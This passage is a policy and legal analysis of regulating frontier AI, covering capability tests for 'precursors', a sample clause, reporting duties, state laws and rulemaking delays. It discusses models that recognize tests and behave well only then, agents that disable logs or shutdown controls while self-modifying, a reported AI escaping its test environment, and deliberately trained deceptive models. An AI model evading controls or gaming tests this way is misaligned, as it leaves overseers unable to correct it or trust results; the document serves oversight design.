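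Even this narrower idea is hard to apply to a model that recognizes tests. If the model's reasoning mentions that a scenario looks artificial, but the model behaves as it would anywhere else, it has deceived nobody. If it behaves well only because the scenario looks like a test, the result is worthless and the model may be the kind the agency is looking for. An examiner who sees only the good behavior can't tell these cases apart. The agency could require more realistic scenarios and compare the results with records of real use, but it shouldn't treat recognition alone as deception.

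Self-modification raises different problems. In **automated tuning**, a program tries many training settings, such as how fast a model learns, and keeps the best. Ganglani calls this a weak form of recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system improves its own design without human help. The term fits poorly when a person has chosen the settings to try and the measure of success, and the tuning program isn't improving itself. A rule can exclude such cases without losing much.

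A **coding agent that edits its own scaffolding** is a more borderline case. Scaffolding is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. If an agent writes itself a better search tool, its parameters stay the same but the whole system can do more, so by any normal reading it has modified its own functions. The Hawley–Blumenthal phrase about circumventing human control also helps separate ordinary engineering, such as improving a search tool, from changes the agency should know about, such as an agent giving itself permission to delete its activity log.

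The hardest case is a model that speeds up AI research, because such models are already in regular use. Rep. Whitesides's office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest laboratories increasingly use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research. A model that helps design its successor hasn't literally modified itself. But many people who worry about self-improvement have exactly this in mind, and a ban that didn't cover it would leave open the main route to self-improvement.

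Whitesides's bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would measure the automation of AI research instead of banning it. CAISI would test how well frontier models do AI research on their own, and it could request companies' internal figures, including estimates of how much work the models complete without human review. It would request those figures under testing agreements between the government and the companies, so a laboratory without an agreement might not have to provide them. Measurement still seems the better starting point, because nobody yet has a good basis for allowing a model to do 40 percent of a laboratory's research but not 60.

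### When the test is wrong

Any capability test will make mistakes, and when a capability is rare, a larger share of the test's alarms will be false. Suppose developers submit 50 models, five of which have the precursor, and the test is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not a model has the precursor. On average, it correctly flags 4.5 of the five and wrongly flags 4.5 of the other 45. Half the alarms are false, and the test still misses 10 percent of the models that have the precursor.

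If officials ban a model on that result alone, there is an even chance that it is not a precursor. A second test would reduce that risk if its errors were independent of the first test's and a model had to fail both. On average, officials would then wrongly flag only 0.45 models that are not precursors, but they would miss about one of the five precursors, up from half of one.

Assuming that the tests are independent is optimistic, because a model that recognizes one test may well recognize the next. If models hide their abilities and the first test catches only 60 percent of precursors, it finds three of the five and still produces 4.5 false alarms. The agency should therefore respond to a first failure by temporarily restricting the model and investigating further, and impose heavier consequences only if other evidence supports the result.

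### A sample clause

The following clause covers one precursor, self-modification that escapes human control. The numbers are illustrative, and an agency would have to justify its own numbers to a court. "Center" means CAISI.

> **(a) Who must test.** A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations shall test it under clause (b) before using it for AI research or giving outsiders access. The developer shall repeat the test after any further training that uses more than 1 percent of the original operations. **(b) Protocol.** The Center shall supply 100 tasks from a secret collection and publish 20 similar ones. In each task, the model has up to 24 hours on an isolated computer to improve its own parameters or scaffolding. The computer contains a control, such as a log, a permission or a shutdown command, that the model is instructed not to change. The developer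 shall provide the best tools it has used with the model. **(c) Scoring.** A model fails a task if it changes its parameters or scaffolding and disables, alters or evades the control. If a model fails five or more tasks, the Center shall test it on 100 new ones. A model that fails five or more tasks in each round has the precursor. **(d) Exclusions.** Clause (c) does not count a change that an employee approved before it took effect, or an automated search in which a person fixed the measure of success and the settings to try. **(e) Safe harbor.** A developer does not violate the precursor ban by having trained or kept a model if the developer followed clause (b), reported the results within three days and restricted access within 24 hours of a failed first round. This protection does not cover a developer that trained the model to pass the test or withheld other evidence of the precursor.

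A developer can read this clause and know what to do, even though the Center keeps the tasks secret. Driving tests are similar, since candidates know what the examiner will look for but not the exact route. Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

The exclusions address automated tuning, and the coding agent with a better search tool passes as long as it does not change the controls. The clause is much less effective for a model that recognizes when it is being tested. Paragraph (e) removes protection from a developer that hides what it knows, but a developer may sincerely believe a misleading test result.

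The clause would also allow a model that complies with every control while rapidly redesigning its successor, because it defines the danger as escape from control. An agency that is concerned about the speed itself needs a separate rule, probably starting with the kind of figures that Whitesides wants CAISI to collect.

### How drug law handles precursors

Drug regulators have dealt with precursors for decades. Since 1988, the Controlled Substances Act has regulated them through two lists rather than banning them all, because many also have ordinary uses. List I contains chemicals that are important to making an illegal drug, such as ephedrine, which is used in methamphetamine. List II contains other chemicals used to make illegal drugs, including common solvents such as acetone. The attorney general, in practice acting through the Drug Enforcement Administration, can add or remove a chemical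 by rule.

A company can look up its product to see whether the rules cover it. The duties also vary with the danger. Companies that distribute List I chemicals generally have to register, and sellers must keep records of certain transactions. Possession becomes a serious crime when someone intends to make an illegal drug, or knows or has good reason to believe that someone else will. The maximum for a List I chemical is 20 years in prison, the same as in the Sanders–Casar bill, but the prosecutor has to prove more than possession.

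Fentanyl regulation shows how a list of precursors can fall behind. The Drug Enforcement Administration listed one fentanyl precursor, NPP, in 2007, then added 4-anilinopiperidine in 2020 and 4-piperidone in 2023 as traffickers found other ways to make the drug. AI developers could change methods faster than traffickers did, and they wouldn't need a new supplier to do it.

A list of AI capabilities would also be less certain than a list of chemicals. Acetone is the same substance in every laboratory, but a model's test score can change with its instructions, its tools and the time it has to work. An AI list would in effect be a list of tests, and the agency would have to keep revising the tests as well as the entries.

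Congress tried to address substitution among finished drugs with a 1986 law on "analogues", substances substantially similar to the most tightly controlled ones. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court thought this requirement eased any vagueness problem. An AI rule could likewise combine a list of specific tests with a backup provision for similar capabilities. The backup provision would apply only to developers that knew what their models could do.

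### The objection from ordinary research

Critics argue that precursor bans would catch work that laboratories do every day. The sponsors say AI now in use has the traits their bill would ban, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Ganglani thinks the precursor provision should worry engineers more than the prison sentence does.

A flat ban on systems that can deceive humans would also make some safety research illegal. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave deceptively under certain conditions to test whether standard safety training would remove the behavior, and found that it often didn't. A rule needs at least a research exemption, perhaps one that requires registration and isolated computers, much as drug law lets registered scientists work with controlled substances.

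Supporters of the ban reply, reasonably, that the presence of these traits in current systems is the reason to act. If the definition of "precursor" covered no existing system, the agency would have nothing to regulate until very late. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a recent case in which an AI system broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organization's live systems, which no federal agency could foresee. Not all researchers oppose the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff.

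But this reply is a much better argument for registration, testing and reporting than for a ban. Acetone belongs on a precursor list because the law still lets people use it. If the Sanders–Casar bill really would prohibit every system that can deceive a human or modify its own functions, the critics are right about that provision. The agency might not be able to fix it by rule, because it could define unclear terms but couldn't permit what Congress had plainly forbidden. The sponsors would do better to ban only superintelligence itself and let the agency set the duties on precursors according to test results.

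## Writing the monitoring duties

Once an agency has defined the systems it wants to regulate, it has to specify their developers' duties. A monitoring duty is a legal duty to register, report, test, keep records or admit inspectors. Three states have enacted such duties, and federal officials have drafted others.

### What each duty has to specify

A developer can comply with a duty only if it knows whether the duty applies, what triggers it, when it is due and what form it takes. The rule also needs a penalty. The table gives one possible federal version, with illustrative figures.

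| Duty | Who | Trigger | Deadline | Form | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Developers and data center owners above a compute threshold | A plan to train or build | 30 days before starting | Owners, contacts, locations | Daily fine until the company files |
| Periodic report | Registered companies | End of each quarter | 15 days later | Answers to set questions, signed by an executive | Daily fine, and more for a false answer |
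| Incident report | Developer of the model | Reasonable belief that a listed event has happened | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Short notice, then updates | Fine per incident, and more for concealment |
| Testing | Developer of the model | Completion of training | Before release or use in AI research | The agency's protocol, with full logs | No release until the developer complies |
| Record-keeping | Registered companies | Creation of the record | Keep for five years after the model's retirement | Unaltered, searchable files | Fine, and a presumption against the company in court |
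| Inspection | Whoever controls the site | The agency's schedule, or a warrant | At the agreed time | Access to named rooms, logs and staff | Fine or suspension of a license |

Small differences in what starts the reporting clock can matter more than the length of the deadline. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence on a Monday that a model has disabled its own monitoring, and the company's investigators confirm it three weeks later. If the 72 hours run from the company's formal conclusion, the slow investigation gives it three extra weeks to report. Illinois starts the clock when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. New York's law lists both starting points, joined by "or", and doesn't specify that the earlier one controls, so a company that reported late would certainly cite the "or" in its defense.

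Who reports also matters, because developers often rent their computers. The developer knows what it is training, while the data center's owner knows how many chips are running. If both must report, the agency can compare their answers.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

BIS, the export control agency, tried to write such duties in the quarterly reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Because BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, it had to connect its questions to national defense. It argued that arms manufacturers would build advanced models into aircraft, sensors and cyber tools, so officials needed to know who was developing the models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or manipulate them. It justified asking about tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons as a way to learn what adversaries might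 do. This reasoning is coherent, but it treats public safety as a side effect of securing military supply. A company could have resisted any question too far removed from the defense industry.

Any training run above 10^26 operations would have triggered a report, with later refinement counted as training. Acquiring or building a computing cluster would also have triggered one if the cluster had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits a second. BIS counted one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its dangerous abilities, but sensibly left that term out of the trigger, so a company would not have had to decide whether its model was dangerous before it knew whether to report.

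A training run could have required a report even if the cluster it ran on did not. For example, the 25,000-chip data center from earlier could reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days, enough for the run to need a report. If each chip has a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second, the whole cluster peaks at 2.5 × 10^19, a quarter of the reporting threshold for clusters.

Companies would have had to notify BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October of anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. A company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete a deficient filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report after a notification would have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

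This schedule relies mainly on the six-month forecast to give BIS early notice of a training run. Suppose a company decides on April 20 to start a 116-day run on May 1. Because it has just missed the April reporting date, it notifies BIS on July 15. If BIS sends its questions a week later, the answers are due on August 21, four days before training ends. Companies rarely arrange such a large run in ten days, but they might extend a smaller one past the threshold at short notice. Requiring companies to report before they cross the threshold would close this gap.

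BIS listed four topics for its questions:

- training activities and the security around them
- who owns the model's weights and how they protect them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave
- other information about safety, reliability or national security risks

The proposal's list was not exhaustive, and the exact questions would have come in later instructions. That would have let BIS keep up with the technology, but a company could not have known from the rule what it would have to disclose. The proposal set no penalty of its own, but under the Defense Production Act, willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model, though executives might take the prison term more seriously.

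BIS gave the public 30 days to comment and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how to store information it called "extremely sensitive". It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of work for one employee.

President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Section 705 remained in force, but the order had supplied the proposal's instruction to collect reports, its four topics and its initial thresholds. The rule had only been proposed, so companies were not yet required to report quarterly. Another administration could revive the text, but a later President could again revoke the order behind it. A statute would give the reporting duty a much firmer basis.

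### How incident reporting stalled

A statute alone doesn't put a duty into effect if the duty depends on an unfinished rule. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which gives companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and unrelated to CAISI. But *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that Congress left CISA to settle key terms by rule, including which companies the law covers.

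Congress gave CISA until March 15, 2024 to propose the rule and then 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal in April 2024 and missed the final deadline in October 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that a lapse in government funding forced CISA to postpone public meetings planned for March 2026. CISA held them in June.

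On October 1, the final rule went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. It was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). At that point, more than four and a half years after Congress acted, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

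Much of the dispute was about who has to report. The proposal covered every organization in 16 critical sectors that was too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that met special criteria. *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026* puts the total at over 300,000. Many participants in the June meetings wanted CISA to drop the size test. Others objected that a company would have to report incidents in systems unrelated to critical infrastructure, which could send CISA too many useless reports. Officials repeatedly asked those who wanted narrower definitions to suggest specific wording.

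Companies also wanted to avoid reporting the same incident twice. CIRCIA excuses a company that already gives another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, if the agencies have agreed to share it. Fein and colleagues note that the proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. The National Cyber Director has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

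Coverage would be easier for a frontier AI agency, which would be dealing with perhaps 15 companies. Defining an incident could be harder, because companies have much more experience with data breaches than with models that evade control. Congress could prevent the worst delay by putting a workable definition in the statute with a start date and letting the agency improve it later.

### Duties under state law

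Laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place most of the heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
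| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
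| Power to add detail | May designate equivalent federal rules | May add reporting and publication duties | Sets forms and designates equivalent federal rules on its website |

Large developers in all three states must also publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's and New York's requirements for these frameworks are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

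The incident definitions are narrow. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definitions.

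The escape from a testing environment that Rep. Whitesides's office described would probably not qualify either. Nobody seems to have been injured, so it would count only if the system had deceived its developer in the way the laws require. A federal rule should list theft and escape as reportable events in their own right, because an agency that hears about an escape only after somebody is hurt loses most of the benefit of early reporting.

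New York's penalties also have a gap. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the clause that allows fines of up to $3 million covers only large developers. The state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register by filing its disclosure statement, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The daily charge comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to register. The minimum under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be a thousand times higher. New York's fine gives a developer little reason to register, though it might still do so to avoid the publicity.

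New York's office has the broadest power to make further rules. It could probably use that power to request reports of thefts that injure nobody, although a developer would argue that the legislature left them out on purpose. The office has already opened registration, and the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

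Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies claim. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer must see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a developer can satisfy the Illinois law by complying with an equivalent federal regime only if that regime also requires independent audits. A federal agency that wanted to spare companies duplicate work would therefore have to require such audits too.

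### Paperwork and secrets

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that plans to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions usually needs OIRA's approval first. The agency invites comments on the questions, and OIRA gives an approved form a control number valid for up to three years. The agency generally can't penalize a company for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number.

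An agency regulating only eight frontier developers could not safely assume that its reporting rules were exempt from OIRA approval. Government regulations presume that questions sent to all or most of an industry reach at least ten respondents, the threshold for requiring approval. BIS planned to use the approval number it already had for surveys of defense suppliers. That would have saved time, but a company could have questioned whether OIRA's approval covered a permanent system of AI reports. Congress can avoid the problem by exempting the reports from the approval process, as it did in CIRCIA.

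Developers worry more about whether the government will disclose their answers. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information a company keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too. The Defense Production Act gives stronger protection by barring officials from publishing what they collect under it unless the President finds that withholding the information would harm national defense.

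An agency should announce any plans to publish information before it collects it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. The government could owe a company compensation for breaking a promise of confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted its data knowing that officials might disclose it.

Legal secrecy doesn't stop hackers, though. Participants in the CIRCIA meetings warned that CISA would be collecting descriptions of companies' unfixed security weaknesses in one place. An AI agency holding several laboratories' model weights would be an even more attractive target, so it should normally test the weights where they are stored and keep only the results.

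Secrecy also makes the agency harder to check. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws; Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes California's exemption. New York will publish anonymized totals from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but anonymity is difficult when only a handful of companies could have had the incident.

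CIRCIA also bars regulators from bringing enforcement cases based on the contents of a report, a protection that an AI statute should copy only in part. It encourages companies to be frank, but an AI agency that learned of an escaped model would need to act on the report at once. Congress could protect a company from fines for what it honestly reported and still let the agency order the company to shut the model down.

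### Inspections and the data center

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes, but it places few limits on an agency's power to require written reports. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency can demand information if it has the authority to ask, the demand is reasonably specific and the answers are relevant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court added that a business must normally have a chance to contest a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing.

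Entering the building is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to see the private areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business, and the owner refused to admit him without a warrant. The Court sided with the owner even though Congress had expressly authorized inspections. The mention of "premises" in section 705 would therefore not have let BIS enter a laboratory without consent or a warrant. But the Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. An agency doesn't need to suspect a particular company if it selects sites under a neutral plan, such as visiting every registered data center once a year.

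Inspectors may inspect businesses in a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires a substantial government interest, a need for warrantless visits and a statute that limits their time, place and scope. In *Patel* the Court refused to add hotels to this category, noting that it had included only four industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards.

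AI developers would say that their industry has no history of close regulation. The government's best answer is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, in which the Court said that a long history could not be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never be inspected without a warrant. A licensing statute with detailed safety rules would make the government's argument much stronger than one that required only quarterly reports.

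A rule that gave a federal inspector a permanent badge and a live feed from a data center's computers would test all these limits. A warrant for a particular search doesn't suit continuous access, so the government would have to rely on the exception for closely regulated industries or make access a condition of a license.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Its rules require the operator to give them free office space and the same access that regular employees have. Licensing also affects whether required access counts as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land. The Court distinguished health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit, provided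 that they are related and proportionate to the risk.

A proportionate rule would collect less than a full live feed. To know whether a run has crossed 10^26 operations, the agency needs only a daily total. The 25,000-chip cluster performs about 8.6 × 10^23 operations a day, so officials could watch a run approach the threshold for weeks without reading any code or training data. A standardized meter of this kind would probably still count as a collection under the Paperwork Reduction Act, whereas an inspector's own observations would not.

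A meter can't show what the chips are working on or whether a developer has split one run between two sites. To find out, inspectors would need logs of individual jobs, which they could examine on periodic visits and leave on the premises. In a rented data center, the rule should limit inspectors to logs of the developer's own jobs. The other customers, which may be hospitals or banks, haven't accepted any license conditions and keep their Fourth Amendment rights.

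## Notice and comment, step by step

Suppose Congress gives the Commerce Secretary the power to define precursors by rule, and the department wants to adopt the sample clause on self-modification. The department can't simply publish the clause and start enforcing it. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Rule making* (2023), which lawyers cite as 5 U.S.C. 553, requires it to publish a notice, let the public comment, explain its final decision and normally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Presidents and later Congresses have added more steps. A fairly brisk schedule might look like this:

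| Step | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The department asks the public questions | 3 |
| Drafting | Staff write the rule, gather evidence and estimate costs | 9 |
| First OIRA review | The White House and other agencies examine the draft | 3 |
| Comment period | The department publishes the proposal and anyone can respond | 2 |
| Analysis and revision | Staff answer the significant comments and rewrite the rule | 8 |
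| Second OIRA review | The White House examines the final version | 3 |
| Delay before effect | The department publishes the rule and Congress can object | 2 |
| **Total** | | **30** |

### Before the proposal

The department would probably begin with a request for information, which is a published list of questions. No law requires one, but officials would need facts they don't have, such as how often a harmless model fails a control test by accident. They should expect many responses, since the White House received more than 10,000 when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025.

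An agency can also issue a more formal "advance notice" of a proposed rule. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, a study by an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, found that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cautions that agencies may issue these notices mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious, so the figures don't show that the notices cause the delay.

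Staff then write the rule and a preamble explaining the reasons for it. They also estimate the rule's costs and benefits and consider its effect on small businesses. This work is slow and can be expensive. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study of 16 rules by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that most spent at least as long in preparation as they did between proposal and final publication. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than $13 million on expert panels, meetings and analysis for a group of seven drinking-water rules.

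### White House review

The draft then goes to OIRA. Under OIRA's current definition, a rule is economically significant if it has an annual effect of $100 million or more. The precursor rule could easily reach that figure. If a failed test delayed a model that brings in $1.2 billion a year, each month of delay would hold up $100 million of revenue. Even if the rule fell below the threshold, OIRA could review it because it raises new legal and policy issues.

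OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies, which for this rule would surely include the Defense and Energy Departments, and returns it with questions and suggested changes. OIRA reviewed 12 of the rules in GAO's sample, and agencies changed ten of them as a result, including the binding text of four. One change cut how long dietary supplement companies had to keep reserve samples, from three years to two.

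The executive order behind these reviews limits them to 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to JD Supra's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*. An agency's head can also ask for more time, so some reviews run well past the limit. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, puts the average at 137 days in 2013 and 78 days in 2025. Among the 449 reviews in 2025, those of economically significant rules took 40 days on average, while the others took 89.

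An AI regulator shouldn't count on a 40-day review. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* explains that OIRA has promised quick reviews only for deregulation. The limit is 28 days in most cases and 14 days for repealing rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. These limits would cover a rule repealing an AI testing duty, but not the rule that created it.

Congress used to be able to avoid this step by giving the work to an independent commission. Since February 2025, a presidential order has required those commissions to submit their significant rules too, under procedures set out in OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). Congress could still exempt an AI regulator by statute, as *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recommends. Another order from early 2025 requires agencies to identify ten existing rules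 for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Unlike the Commerce Department, which has many existing rules, the new department in the Sanders–Casar bill would start with none to repeal.

### The proposal and the comments

The department then publishes its notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the department's legal authority and either set out the proposed rule or describe the issues. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. For this rule, the summary could read: "Developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10^25 operations would have to test whether a model escapes human control when it modifies itself. They would have to report the results and restrict access to models that fail."

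Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period. Mark and Scher say it normally lasts 30 to 60 days, and 180 days for some complex rules. Anyone can comment, and submissions can range from a one-line complaint to a 200-page engineering study.

The department can adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, but it must consider their comments. Courts require it to respond only to significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. Mark and Scher overstate this duty when they describe it as covering every comment.

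A careful commenter would catch a mistake in the sample clause, which requires a new test after any further training that uses more than 1 percent of the original operations. A developer could train a model 30 more times, using 0.9 percent each time, and never repeat the test, even though the extra training would add up to 27 percent. The department could fix this by counting all training since the last test. If it ignored the comment, the rule would have a serious loophole and an opponent would have a good argument in court.

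### The final rule and Congress

After revising the rule, the department sends it through OIRA again and publishes it with the "concise general statement" of basis and purpose that section 553 requires. For a contested rule, this statement can run to hundreds of pages because it has to answer the significant comments.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 adds a longer waiting period, which overlaps with the first. The department must send the rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO, and a major rule generally can't take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. Congress can cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which senators can't filibuster, and the department then can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. Since the President can veto the resolution, cancellation is most likely just after a change of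 administration.

Agencies often fail to give Congress enough time. This was the most common breach GAO found in one review of the Act, and the risk was high when OIRA finished its review within three months of the planned effective date. GAO has also asked Congress to specify when a rule counts as received.

Elections make the schedule riskier. If the department began work in January 2027, the final version would reach OIRA in February 2029, a month after the next presidential inauguration. A new President could stop the rule without Congress.

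### How long rules take

The 16 rules in GAO's study took just over four years on average to complete. GAO picked them at random from the significant health, safety, environmental and financial rules that four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over three at the Transportation Department, five and a half at EPA and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. One rule took nearly 14 years. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all rules, and the agencies had to estimate when work on each of the 16 began.

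Public Citizen's average for economically significant rules is much shorter, about 2.4 years. Its researchers counted from when an agency first listed a rule in the government's published agenda, so they left out any earlier work. The 30-month schedule is about average by their measure but optimistic by GAO's. In one of the worst delays, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than 19 years to finish its silica dust rule, as Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* article reports.

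Very little of this comes directly from section 553, whose only fixed period is 30 days. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because judges, Congress and the White House kept demanding more analysis. Agencies responded by spending years on each rule, avoiding revisions of old rules and relying on guidance instead.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this idea in a 2010 study of thousands of federal rules and concluded that procedural requirements generally didn't prevent agencies from acting in reasonable time. Two years later they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification. Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied that most rules in such a large sample are routine, while McGarity was worried about the important and contested ones. Counts of published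 rules also leave out any rules that officials were too discouraged to attempt.

Both sides can be right about different rules. Agencies issue thousands of rules without much trouble, but a precursor rule would be new, expensive and fiercely contested, the kind of rule McGarity had in mind. An agency's reluctance to reopen a finished rule could do more harm than the delay in issuing it, because an AI rule will need revision much sooner than most.

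### The nuclear commission's Part 53

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recently finished a comparable technical rule. Most of its licensing rules assumed large reactors cooled by ordinary water, but companies now want to build smaller reactors and some that use other coolants. A January 2019 statute required the commission to finish rules covering any reactor design by the end of 2027, according to Utility Dive. The new rule, Part 53, is an optional alternative to the older licensing routes.

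- **March 1, 2023:** NRC staff sent a draft proposal to the commissioners.
- **March 4, 2024:** The commissioners told them to revise it substantially.
- **October 31, 2024:** The NRC published the proposal and opened a 60-day comment period, which it later extended.
- **March 25, 2026:** The NRC (2026) announced the final rule.
- **April 29, 2026:** The rule took effect.

The NRC finalized its Part 53 rule more than seven years after the statute, following nearly six years of rulemaking and dozens of public meetings, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* shows that the commission still finished well ahead of its deadline.

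Public comment took up little of this time. The draft spent 20 months inside the agency between the staff's submission and publication, ten times as long as the original comment period. The NRC also had decades of experience and regulated a technology that changed slowly, advantages a new AI regulator would not have.

### What happens to AI in 30 months

An agency that began the 30-month schedule in June 2024 would have a rule in force in December 2026. It would have sent out its first questions before o1 came out and closed its comment period in October 2025.

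In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. This improvement took eight months, the same amount of time the schedule allows for analyzing comments.

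How badly the rule had aged would depend on its contents. A list of abilities that seemed alarming in 2024 would probably be useless. A duty to run CAISI's current tests would hold up much better if the rule let the center replace the test tasks.

Mark and Scher conclude that ordinary rulemaking is too slow to keep up with improvements in AI. They are right about rules that describe the technology in detail. Their argument is weaker for duties to register, keep records and report incidents, because these don't depend much on how a model works.

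Deadlines in the bills may not solve the problem. At the 2025 average length, two OIRA reviews would use up 156 of the 180 days that FRONTIER allows for its main rules, leaving 24 for everything else, including public comment. CISA missed a much longer deadline for its cyber incident rule. For a short deadline to work, Congress would need to exempt the rule from OIRA review or require OIRA to finish within a couple of weeks.

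### Evidence that the agency can't safely publish

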